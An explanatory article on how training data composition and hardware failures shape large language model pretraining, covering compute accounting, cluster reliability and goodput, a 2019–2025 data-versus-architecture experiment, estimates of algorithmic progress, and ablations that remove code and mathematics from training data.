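# How pretraining data composition and hardware failure rates affect frontier training progress

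## How a pretraining run turns data and chips into capability

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of setting them. It runs for weeks or months on thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The accelerators process trillions of words of text and adjust the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Later stages build on the pretrained model to produce an assistant or an agent.

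The model's final capability depends on how much computation the run completes and how much the model improves per unit of computation. Hardware failures reduce the amount of computation completed, and on a big cluster a chip breaks every few hours or sooner. The mix of training text affects the improvement per unit of computation, because the model learns more from some text than from other text.

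Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example, although it is far behind the frontier of late 2026. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports its parameter count, token count and chip count, along with a breakdown of what went wrong during training. Developers seldom disclose all four.

### Tokens, loss and the data mixture

Language models work on tokens, short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and its training text contained 15.6 trillion tokens.

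At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The training program then looks up the probability that went to the token that actually follows. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over many positions:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, while one that guessed evenly among 128,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.8. After each batch of text, the program computes the gradient, a list of how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Meta planned for roughly a million of these steps.

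Loss differs from capability, and the link between them has to be found empirically. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta trained small models and fitted a line relating training computation to the loss on correct answers to benchmark questions. Meta then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to the share of questions answered correctly. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of computation and was only slightly below the large model's actual score. A fitted formula that predicts loss from model size and the amount of data is called a scaling law, and most planning of large runs relies on some version of one.

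The data mixture is the share of training tokens that comes from each kind of source. Llama 3's final mixture was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Meta built a classifier to find categories that are over-represented on the web, such as arts and entertainment, and reduced their share. During the run, it also added non-English text, mathematics and recent web pages, and cut back subsets it now judged to be of poor quality.

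Comparing two data mixtures is harder than comparing two models trained on the same text, because loss on any given text favours the model trained on more similar data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, therefore scores models on benchmark questions. Benchmark scores are noisier than loss, but they are closer to measuring what people want from a model.

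### Counting the computation

The unit of training computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the total is approximately

C = 6ND

The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes 2 floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about twice as many, bringing the total to about 6. Training Llama 3 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens therefore took 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is the figure Meta gives.

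The rule is an approximation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the OpenAI paper the rule comes from, leaves out the table that turns tokens into numbers and the computation that relates each token to the others in a long passage. That computation is a small fraction of the total when the model is wide compared with the length of the passage. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) includes both and keeps the factor of 6.

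Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. For these models, N counts only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, puts Trinity Large's training compute at 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for 17 trillion tokens. The model has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. If all 400 billion had been active, training on the same text would have taken about thirty times as much compute.

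The 6ND estimate of training compute doesn't depend on what the tokens contain. Training a model on a trillion tokens of spam takes the same compute as training it on a trillion tokens of textbooks, so any benefit from better text has to be accounted for separately.

In hardware terms, EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* writes C as the number of chips, times the operations per second that each one actually performs, times the length of the run. Dividing C by the first two gives the training time. *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, from How To Scale Your Model, an online textbook written at Google DeepMind, calculates that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 would take 44 days to train on 8,960 TPUs running at 40% of their peak speed. For the 405-billion-parameter model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, each running at 41% of a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the same calculation gives about 66 days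 if the run is never interrupted.

### Why one stopped chip can stop all of them

Training does stop at times, and each stop wastes a lot of chip time because of how the chips share the work. In Llama 3's main configuration, each batch of about 16 million tokens was split among 128 groups of 128 GPUs. A group needs many chips because the model does not fit on one. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, from How To Scale Your Model, counts about ten bytes of memory per parameter, which covers the parameter itself and the optimizer state (running averages kept during training). At that rate, Llama 3's 405 billion parameters need about 4 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes.

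Each group computes a gradient from its own share of the text. At the end of the step, the chips combine their gradients in an exchange called AllReduce, so every group applies the same update to the parameters. The next step can begin only after this update. At Llama 3's speed, a step takes about six seconds.

Synchronous training keeps all copies of the model identical by having the GPUs exchange results at every step, which makes a run easier to reason about and debug. But the exchange cannot finish until the last contribution arrives, so a single slow GPU can hold back thousands of healthy ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* notes that a single failed GPU may force a restart of the whole job. Engineers have proposed looser schemes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes one that splits a cluster into groups,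 which train separately and merge their parameters from time to time without waiting for a group that has dropped out. According to the same paper, large-scale pretraining still relies heavily on step-by-step synchronization.

After a failure, a training run can resume from its last checkpoint, a regularly saved copy of the model and optimizer state. *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, by the research group Epoch AI, divides the time lost to failures into three parts: saving checkpoints, redoing the work done since the last one, and replacing the broken hardware and loading the saved state. Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work lost to failures, so there is a best interval between checkpoints, and it gets shorter as failures become more frequent.

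### How often a cluster fails

If chips fail independently and at a steady rate, the failure rates add up. Doubling the number of chips doubles the number of failures per day and halves the average time between them:

mean time between failures of the cluster = mean time between failures per chip ÷ number of chips

A chip that fails on average once every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, looks very reliable on its own. But a cluster of 100,000 such chips has a failure every half hour on average, and a cluster of a million has one every three minutes. Over a 60-day run, the cluster of 100,000 would have about 2,900 failures. Its chance of running for any given hour without a failure is e⁻², or 14%.

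If each chip fails on average once every 50,000 hours, one of Llama 3's 16,384 GPUs would fail about every three hours. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) lists a later Meta run, Llama 4 Behemoth, at 32,000 H100s and 30 trillion tokens. At the same failure rate, one of those GPUs would fail about every hour and a half.

The 50,000-hour figure is rough. Epoch AI derived it from the Llama 3 run by dividing total GPU time by the number of unexpected interruptions, some of which came from software bugs. It is therefore the average GPU time between interruptions, and a poor guide to how long a GPU lasts. The rate also isn't steady, since new hardware tends to fail more often in its first months. A power cut can stop thousands of chips at once, which violates the assumption that chips fail independently.

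### Utilization, effective training time and goodput

Engineers use three percentages to describe how well a cluster is doing, and people often mistake one for another.

Hardware utilization, or model FLOPs utilization (MFU), is the rate at which the chips perform the operations the model requires while the run is executing training steps, divided by the hardware's peak rate. Llama 3 reached 38–43%. The remaining capacity is lost to things such as moving data between chips and waiting for other chips to finish, so even a cluster with no broken parts would have a similar MFU.

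Effective training time is the share of elapsed time that a job spends on useful training. Meta reports more than 90% for Llama 3. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports up to 97% and gives utilization separately. The two measures can differ widely. A survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), cites a run that should have taken about 25 days at its measured utilization but took 57. The survey attributes the extra time, 56% of the total, to failures.

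The length of each recovery matters as much here as the number of failures. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) writes the measure as

effective training time = 1 − (start-up time + number of failures × time to recover) ÷ total elapsed time

Suppose a cluster runs for half an hour between failures. The run loses 9% of its time if each recovery takes three minutes, and 25% if each takes ten.

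Goodput is the share of the cluster's allocated capacity that goes into useful training steps. For a job that runs on all of its chips or not at all, goodput nearly equals effective training time. The two differ when a run continues with some chips missing. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulates 2.4 million chips in two independent groups. The simulated system runs training steps 80% of the time, but its goodput is only 54% because part of the cluster is down for much of that time.

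Companies also define goodput differently. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's version as the product of three terms. Scheduling goodput is the share of time for which a job has all the chips it needs. Runtime goodput is the share of that time spent on progress that a checkpoint has saved, so work lost in a crash does not count. Program goodput is the computation's ideal running time divided by its actual running time, which makes it similar to utilization. A cluster with perfect scheduling, 90% runtime goodput and 41% program goodput would have a goodput of 37% by Google's definition. A company that counts only runtime goodput would report 90% for the same cluster.

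### Effective compute

These pieces fit into one product:

effective compute = chips × speed × utilization × goodput × time × data multiplier × model multiplier

Speed here is the peak speed of one chip, and goodput excludes utilization, which is a separate factor in the product. Multiplying the terms up to and including time gives the computation the run actually performs. For Llama 3 405B, 16,384 chips at 989 trillion operations per second each, with 41% utilization and 90% goodput, reach 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs in about 74 days, compared with 66 days without interruptions.

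The last two terms are compute multipliers. A multiplier of 3 means that the new recipe needs a third of the compute to match the old one's result. To measure a multiplier, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* trains models at several compute budgets, finds the smallest budget at which the new recipe matches a reference score, and divides the reference recipe's budget by it. The data multiplier covers changes to the text, and the model multiplier covers changes to the architecture, optimizer and training settings. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, likewise defines effective compute as the efficiency gain times the training compute.

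A multiplier has meaning only relative to a reference recipe and a test, and it can change with scale. In Epoch AI's example, the gain from the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Multiplying the data and model terms together also assumes they are independent, meaning that better text helps an old design by the same factor as a new one. This assumption has to be tested, though the small-scale evidence so far mostly supports it.

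Because the terms multiply, a 10% rise in goodput has the same effect as 10% more chips or a data multiplier of 1.1. Goodput cannot exceed 100%, so a run at 90% could gain at most 11% from eliminating failures, while data multipliers have no such ceiling. Failures can therefore make a large difference to progress only where goodput is well below Llama 3's, or where it would fall steeply on bigger clusters.

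### What comes after pretraining

A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions until it has been post-trained. Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of post-training, each combining supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, with direct preference optimization, which trains it on pairs of answers that people have ranked. Reinforcement learning is another post-training method, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

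Post-training has become much more important since Llama 3. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling post-training on a smaller model. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* attributes many of the gains of the last two years to reinforcement learning. Pretraining therefore explains only part of what a finished model can do.

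Reliability figures for RL post-training and pretraining are not directly comparable either. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) counts attempts that the model has to regenerate after a crash as effective training time, whereas in pretraining, time spent replaying text after a crash normally counts as lost.

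## Data against model design: an experiment on recipes from 2019 to 2025

When a new model beats an older one that used the same amount of compute, its developer has usually changed both the training text and the model design, so it is unclear which change helped. In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment that varied the two separately and found that most of the gain in public pretraining recipes between 2019 and 2025 came from the text. Their models were tiny, though, and researchers disagree about what they have been measuring when they report "algorithmic progress".

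For each of the seven years, Patel and Han picked one open model recipe and one public corpus (a body of training text) and trained combinations of them from scratch. The recipes range from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to OLMo-2, from the Allen Institute for AI. Both are Transformers, but OLMo-2 has a better optimizer, encodes token positions differently, and includes several changes that keep training stable. The earliest corpus is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest is UltraFineWeb, whose makers took scrapes of the whole web and used a classifier to select the pages most likely to improve a model.

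The compute budgets ran from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The largest is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens, by the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Training Llama 3 405B took nearly four million times that much compute. At each budget, Patel and Han tried several splits between parameters and tokens and kept the best. They scored the models on OLMES, which averages ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

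### Reading a compute multiplier off two curves

The compute multiplier is the ratio between the training compute needed to reach the same benchmark score with the old corpus and with the new one. On a graph of score against compute, it is the horizontal gap between the two corpora's curves, expressed as a ratio.

At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, Patel and Han measured a compute multiplier of 12.0x from six years of better data. A model trained on the newest corpus therefore needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to match one trained on the oldest corpus with 10¹⁹. Six years of better model recipes gave 3.7x. Per year, the gains are 1.51x for data and 1.24x for models.

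Patel and Han describe the data gain as 3.24 times the model gain, which is the ratio of the two multipliers. Because multipliers compound, comparing their logarithms is fairer. On that scale, data accounts for about 65% of the combined gain.

### Are the two gains independent?

Patel and Han conclude that the gains mostly don't interact. They scored all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and fitted a simple sum:

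score = average + model effect + data effect

The sum explains 88% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.88). The other 12% comes from interaction and noise.

Changing the model and data together gained less than the product of their separate gains. Going from the 2019 model on 2019 data to the 2025 model on 2025 data gained 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, while the product of the separate gains is 12.0 × 3.7, or 44x. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because lowering both separate estimates by one standard deviation and raising the joint estimate by one standard deviation still leaves a product of 26x and a joint gain of 20x.

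Both results can be right, because the fit adds benchmark points at one compute budget, while a multiplier converts points into compute. That conversion depends on how steeply the score rises with compute. Suppose the new corpus adds 8.6 points, the new model recipe adds 4.5, and together they add exactly 13.1. If ten times the compute is worth 8 points, these gains convert to about 12x, 3.7x and 43x. But if the modern combination has a steeper curve, on which ten times the compute is worth 11 points, its 13.1-point lead is worth only about 15x, rather than the 43x found by multiplying the two separate gains.

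A high R² is also compatible with a real interaction between data and model. Measured in powers of ten, the advantage over the 2019 pair is 1.08 for new data alone, 0.57 for the new model alone and 1.18 for both. If the two effects were independent, they would add up to 1.65. Yet the best additive fit to these three numbers and the 2019 pair's zero explains 94% of their variance.

The order of the changes affects how much credit each one gets. Starting from the 2019 pair, switching to the new data first brings a 12x gain, and the new model recipe then adds only about 1.25x. If the model changes first, it brings 3.7x, and the new data then adds about 4x. Data contributes more in either order, but only slightly more when the model changes first. The usual formula for effective compute would multiply the two gains measured from the 2019 pair, 12x and 3.7x, and overstate the combined gain by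 a factor of three.

### How far the result travels

Patel and Han acknowledge several limitations. They ran each cell of the 49-cell grid only once, although they used at least three random seeds for the scaling curves. They had to extrapolate the multipliers for one model recipe, GPT-NeoX, and one corpus, the Pile. They also tuned little besides the learning rate, so the true uncertainty on the model side is wider than their error bars.

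The Pile scored much worse than the older OpenWebText. It mixes 22 sources, including medical papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, and little of that helps with the everyday English questions in OLMES. The corpora could have ranked quite differently on a benchmark of programming problems. The 12x figure therefore measures a gain on the kind of question in OLMES.

Scale is a bigger worry, and it could raise or lower the data multiplier. OpenWebText had enough text for these small runs, but a run as long as Llama 3's would have to go through it more than 1,700 times. A large modern corpus would have an advantage at that length that the experiment could not detect.

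Filtering seems to matter less as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text. The unfiltered sample did worst at low compute, but it beat all five filtered versions for models of at least 330 million parameters that were trained for long enough. Extrapolating from larger samples, they estimate that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, using no filter could become the best choice at about 10³⁰ FLOPs.

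That is about 26,000 times the compute of Llama 3 405B, so the result is no reason to stop filtering now. It also applies to developers who have too little text and spare compute. But it suggests that a multiplier measured on a 290-million-parameter model overstates what the same filter would do for a frontier model. Small tests are still of some use for choosing between corpora, which is easier than predicting how much better one will be. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 corpora and found that the better one at 150 million parameters was also better at 1 billion in about 80% of comparisons.

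Patel and Han think model improvements mainly helped by making very large runs possible, keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A compute multiplier at 10¹⁹ FLOPs doesn't measure that benefit. Some design changes also make much larger runs more efficient. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on one called Canon layers, in a model with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, which takes about 4,800 times Patel and Han's largest compute budget. The modified model matched the standard one's final score on MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem solving, with about 30% fewer tokens, a gain of roughly 1.4x from one change.

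Most of the corpora are drawn from Common Crawl, so the experiment measures how much developers improved at selecting text from a finite stock over six years. It leaves out text that they bought, commissioned or generated.

### The case for a few changes that grow with scale

Epoch AI's 2024 study of historical language models estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where that gain came from. They removed improvements one by one from small models and measured how much more compute the models needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than 2x, and all of them together reduced it by less than 10x.

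They then looked at whether the gains grow with compute. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, which process text one token after another. For each design, they fitted the loss above an unavoidable minimum of 1.9:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute and A is a constant. The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM. Because the exponents differ, the Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM changes with scale and can't be given as a single multiplier. The ratio of the compute an LSTM needs to the compute a Transformer needs for the same performance grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in C therefore multiplies the ratio by about 2.4.

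Extrapolated to 2023 budgets, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a 352x gain. Chinchilla scaling adds a further 3.7x. OpenAI's 2020 scaling law had led developers to spend extra compute mainly on bigger models, but a 2022 DeepMind paper showed that they should increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to Transformers and Chinchilla scaling together account for 88% of the 3,360x total that Gundlach and colleagues reach.

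The total is an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude of compute, from experiments whose largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals ranging from 485x to 35,860x, so the total is less certain than the finding that a few changes dominate.

Patel and Han's experiment could not have detected either change, so its results do not contradict this finding. Its oldest recipe, GPT-2, is already a Transformer, and they chose the best split between parameters and tokens for every recipe, which gives GPT-2 the benefit of Chinchilla scaling. That leaves the smaller refinements since 2018, for which both studies find modest gains. Patel and Han get 3.7x. Gundlach and colleagues added four such refinements to an early-style Transformer and gained only 1.33x, although the separate gains multiply to 3.55x. They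 suspect that the parts of a recipe suit one another, so removing one from a modern model does more damage than its absence did in an old one.

Neither study tests mixtures of experts. OLMo-2 does not use the technique, and Gundlach and colleagues take their 2x estimate for it from the literature. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two papers with much higher estimates, 7x at 10²² FLOPs and 20x at 10²⁰, and in both the gain grows with compute. If these estimates are roughly right, model design has contributed considerably more since 2019 than Patel and Han's 3.7x.

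### The case for data

Before Patel and Han ran their experiment, the AI researcher Beren Millidge had proposed a very similar one, which would train an old and a new architecture on an old and a new dataset to see where the gains come from. He expected the datasets to matter more. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese open model whose architecture and training setup he considers practically identical to Llama 2's. Qwen3 is far better, and he attributes almost all of the difference to bigger datasets aimed more closely at the tasks people care about. This is a judgement from experience, and he gives no measurements to support it.

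Millidge also cites the labs' spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-made training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion. This is good evidence that labs value data, but weaker evidence about pretraining data, since much of the money goes to expert answers and practice environments for post-training.

Epoch AI finds Millidge's point about synthetic data the most persuasive. In distillation, a small model can learn from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so some of what looks like a gain from data comes from compute used in an earlier run.

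*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) divides the progress into more categories. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer probably amount to less than 10x, or about 30% a year. He counts separately the methods that made it practical to process long passages, the tuning of software to particular hardware, better data, and changes such as reinforcement learning that can't be neatly described as efficiency gains. Byrnes says he is not an expert in training language models.

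As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for 6x of the reduction, learning algorithms for 5x, software tuning for 2.5x and data for 8x. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible. His 8x for data is not far from the 12x that Patel and Han later measured, though.

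Byrnes's warning about double counting is more useful. Suppose a lab buys more chips, and utilization falls from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. Calling that a 1.5x algorithmic gain would count it twice if one had already counted the new chips at 60% utilization. Byrnes suspects that something like this inflates the guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency improves about 4x a year.

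An exchange below his post illustrates why comparing finished models rarely shows whether data or model design explains a difference between them. A commenter noted that Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 model, needed about a tenth of the compute of two 2023 model families to get the same score on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, and took this as evidence of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher had about 20 times as much text from books, which could also explain the result.

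### How fast does software improve each year?

Forecasters often assume that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of about 3 each year. This estimate comes from Epoch AI's 2024 study, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64.

One way to make such an estimate is to pick a level of capability and see how much less compute later models needed to reach it. With few models to compare, this can give absurd results. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

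The alternative is a statistical model of how capability depends on compute and time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on one capability scale, using scores from 38 benchmarks. It then estimates how much extra compute raises capability when the recipe stays the same, but only three families of Llama models had enough data for this. The smaller that effect is, the more of the overall improvement must be credited to software. The estimates imply software progress of about 4x a year using the Llama 2 family and about 20x using the Llama 3.1 family.

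Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models. Progress shared across the field raised compute efficiency 7.5x between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.4x a year. Differences between developers, including their datasets, were much larger. Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did. Yet compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, since the top model at the end of the period had used nearly 5,000 times as much as the top model at the start.

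| Estimate | Measured on | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, data and model together | OLMES benchmarks | 1.57x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss | 2.1x |
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | Loss | 3x (1.5x to 64x) |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | about 3.4x |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks combined | 6x (1x to 50x) |
| Anson Ho's guess, in Epoch AI's review | Overall judgement, including post-training | 10x (2x to 50x) |

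Ho, who also led the 2024 study, is uneasy about his own guess. At 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a broadly similar design. He thinks better data and changes whose benefits grow with scale help to explain the high estimates, but he isn't sure they explain them fully.

### Which disagreements come from the choice of measure

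Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same corpus and compared loss, so their experiments couldn't measure gains from better data. The 2024 estimate they tried to explain is also based on loss, and better training text does little to lower a model's loss on unrelated text. Their result comes within a factor of 6.5 of that estimate, but this doesn't mean that data has contributed at most 6.5x to what models can do.

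Millidge expects that Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 at predicting old internet spam and obscure forum posts from 2008. That ability lowers loss on raw web pages, but benchmarks don't measure it. A 2025 study by Saada and co-authors, cited by Mohri and colleagues, gives some experimental support for this difference between loss and benchmarks. It found that filtering for quality could improve benchmark scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text.

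Much of the disagreement over whether progress comes mostly from architecture or mostly from data is therefore about two different quantities. Benchmarks are more relevant for forecasting what models will be able to do, but they have the opposite weakness, because developers can choose training text that resembles the test. Estimates also vary between benchmarks. Mertens and colleagues found shared progress of 11x on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 7.5x on MMLU-Pro over the same period.

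Other disagreements would remain even if all the estimates used the same measure. Patel and Han's experiment gives a low annual rate and finished models give high ones, although all these rates are based on benchmarks. The finished models also had private data, distillation, post-training and far more compute.

The same is true of the value of better corpora. Gundlach and colleagues put it at no more than 3x and left it out of their total because it was too uncertain. Their figure comes from a 2024 study that scored corpora on evaluation tasks, much as Patel and Han did, but at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOPs. Most of the older web corpora in that study were within 3x of one another, although it reported 10x for its own new corpus. The gap between 3x and 12x therefore depends on which corpora one compares and how much the gain shrinks in larger runs. The gap matters for forecasts because a stall in data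 gains would slow progress more if data has been its main source. Patel and Han list a larger version of their experiment first among the follow-ups they would like to see.

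## Removing code and mathematics from the training data

A data multiplier sums up a whole corpus in one number, so it doesn't show which abilities depend on which text. To find out, researchers remove one kind of text and train a new model on the rest. They have done this most often with code and mathematics, which together made up about 42% of Llama 3's training mixture. Without code, models improve at programming far more slowly as their training data grows, but they score slightly higher on some everyday English questions.

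### A scaling law that depends on the mixture

An ordinary scaling law counts tokens without regard to what they contain:

L = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on some test, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The last term is the part of the loss that more data can remove, and the exponent β sets how fast it shrinks.

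In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026), Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis let that speed depend on the mixture. If domain k supplies a share u_k of the tokens, their law multiplies the data term by (u_k D)^(−γ_k u_k) for each domain. Collecting the powers of D gives the exponent that applies to the mixture as a whole:

effective exponent = β + Σ u_k γ_k

Each domain adds its own coefficient γ, weighted by its share of the training data. A positive γ means text from the domain makes the loss on a given benchmark fall faster as the data grows, and a negative γ means the opposite. Each benchmark has its own set of coefficients.

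Hamidieh and colleagues fitted the law to 52 published models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters, whose developers had disclosed their training data. They sorted the data into eight domains: books, code, encyclopedias, law, mathematics, questions and answers, science, and general web pages. Thirty of the models come from *DataDecide*, the Allen Institute for AI's comparison of 25 corpora. One corpus is Dolma 1.7, an open collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. The institute also trained models on versions of Dolma 1.7 without code, without code and mathematics, without Reddit posts, and without Flan, a set of instruction-following examples. It used the same training recipe for each version, so comparing the resulting models is close to a controlled experiment. The other 22 models differ in many ways besides their data.

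The main test is HumanEval, in which a model writes short Python functions that are run to see if they work. More than half of the 52 models solved none of the problems, so Hamidieh and colleagues measured how well each model predicts the reference solution. They measured this in bits per byte, a form of loss that doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens. The ordinary law explained 41% of the variation in this measure among models held out of the fit, and the new law explained 92%.

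Mathematics has the largest coefficient for HumanEval, at +1.34, ahead of code at +0.47. Web pages have a coefficient of −0.45 and books −0.90. Mathematics may rank above code partly because of how the data is labeled, since the mathematics domain includes AlgebraicStack, a collection of mathematical source code.

### What ten times more data buys

Hamidieh and colleagues also fitted a separate exponent for the reducible loss (the part above L∞) to the models trained on each mixture. For HumanEval, the exponent was 0.45 with the full Dolma 1.7 and 0.18 without code.

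| Increase in data | Reducible loss left, with code | Reducible loss left, without code |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 35% | 66% |
| 100 times | 13% | 44% |
| 1,000 times | 4% | 29% |

Halving the reducible loss takes 4.7 times as much data with code in the mixture and 47 times as much without it. The mixture without code needs about 316 times as much data (10^(0.45/0.18)) to match the gain that the full mixture gets from ten times as much.

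A better mixture could also help without changing the exponent. If it halved B and left β at 0.45, its curve would be lower than the old one and parallel to it on a graph with logarithmic axes. Switching to the new mixture would then help as much as using 4.7 times as much data at every scale, so the advantage measured in a small experiment would also hold for a frontier run.

When the exponents differ, the advantage grows with scale, as it did for Transformers over LSTMs. Here the ratio of reducible loss without code to reducible loss with code grows by a factor of 1.9 with each tenfold increase in data. If the two mixtures had equal reducible loss at a billion tokens, the one without code would have 6.5 times as much at a trillion. A data multiplier measured on small models would therefore understate the benefit of code at the frontier.

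The evidence that code changes the slope is suggestive but limited. Every model in *DataDecide* has 100 training tokens per parameter, so the models with more data are also bigger, and the fitted exponent may include some of the benefit of size. The models in the fit have 150 million to 1 billion parameters, so their training data ranges from 15 billion to 100 billion tokens, less than a tenfold increase.

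Hamidieh and colleagues also refitted several older formulas to the same models. One lets the mixture change the level of the curve but not its slope. Its median R² across the benchmarks was 0.910, compared with 0.906 for the new law. The new law did much better on its worst benchmark, at 0.87 against 0.55, so it is the safer predictor. But on a typical benchmark, the two fits are too close to show whether the mixture changes the slope or only the level.

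Two other results suggest that changing the data changes the slope of the scaling curve. *DataDecide* finds that the curves of different corpora often cross, which parallel curves never do, although noise makes some crossings hard to confirm. Hamidieh and colleagues trained small models on the mixtures that their law predicted to be best and worst for HumanEval. The best was half mathematics and 40% code, and the worst was half books and 40% encyclopedia. Going from 30 million parameters and 3 billion tokens to 150 million parameters and 5 billion tokens cut the loss by 35% on the best mixture and 30% on the worst, so the ratio of the worst mixture's loss to the best's increased.

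The law was less reliable at finer distinctions. The mixture it predicted to be best beat the one it predicted to be worst on all three target tests at both model sizes. But at 30 million parameters, a mixture with equal shares of every domain beat the predicted best on a test of following instructions. At 150 million, the equal mixture lost to the predicted worst on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

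### Models that never learn to program

A slower fall in loss can mean no visible progress on the task itself. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple trained one series of models on 75% web pages, 15% code and 10% mathematics, and another only on C4, a cleaned scrape of the web from 2019. The C4 models, trained at 44 compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, stayed at chance on code and mathematics.

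On eight other tests, the C4 models scored more than 10 percentage points above chance and improved predictably with compute. Their accuracy, rescaled so that random guessing counts as zero, followed the same kind of curve as that of the models trained on the mixture:

−ln(accuracy) = A/C^α

C is training compute, and A and α are fitted for each test. A developer who looked only at those eight tests would have seen a healthy scaling trend and no sign of what the models couldn't do.

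C4 is an extreme case because some of its cleaning rules are meant to remove text that looks like code, as Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen note in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024). The largest C4 run also used less than 1/6,000 of Llama 3 405B's compute, so the experiment doesn't rule out some ability appearing with more compute.

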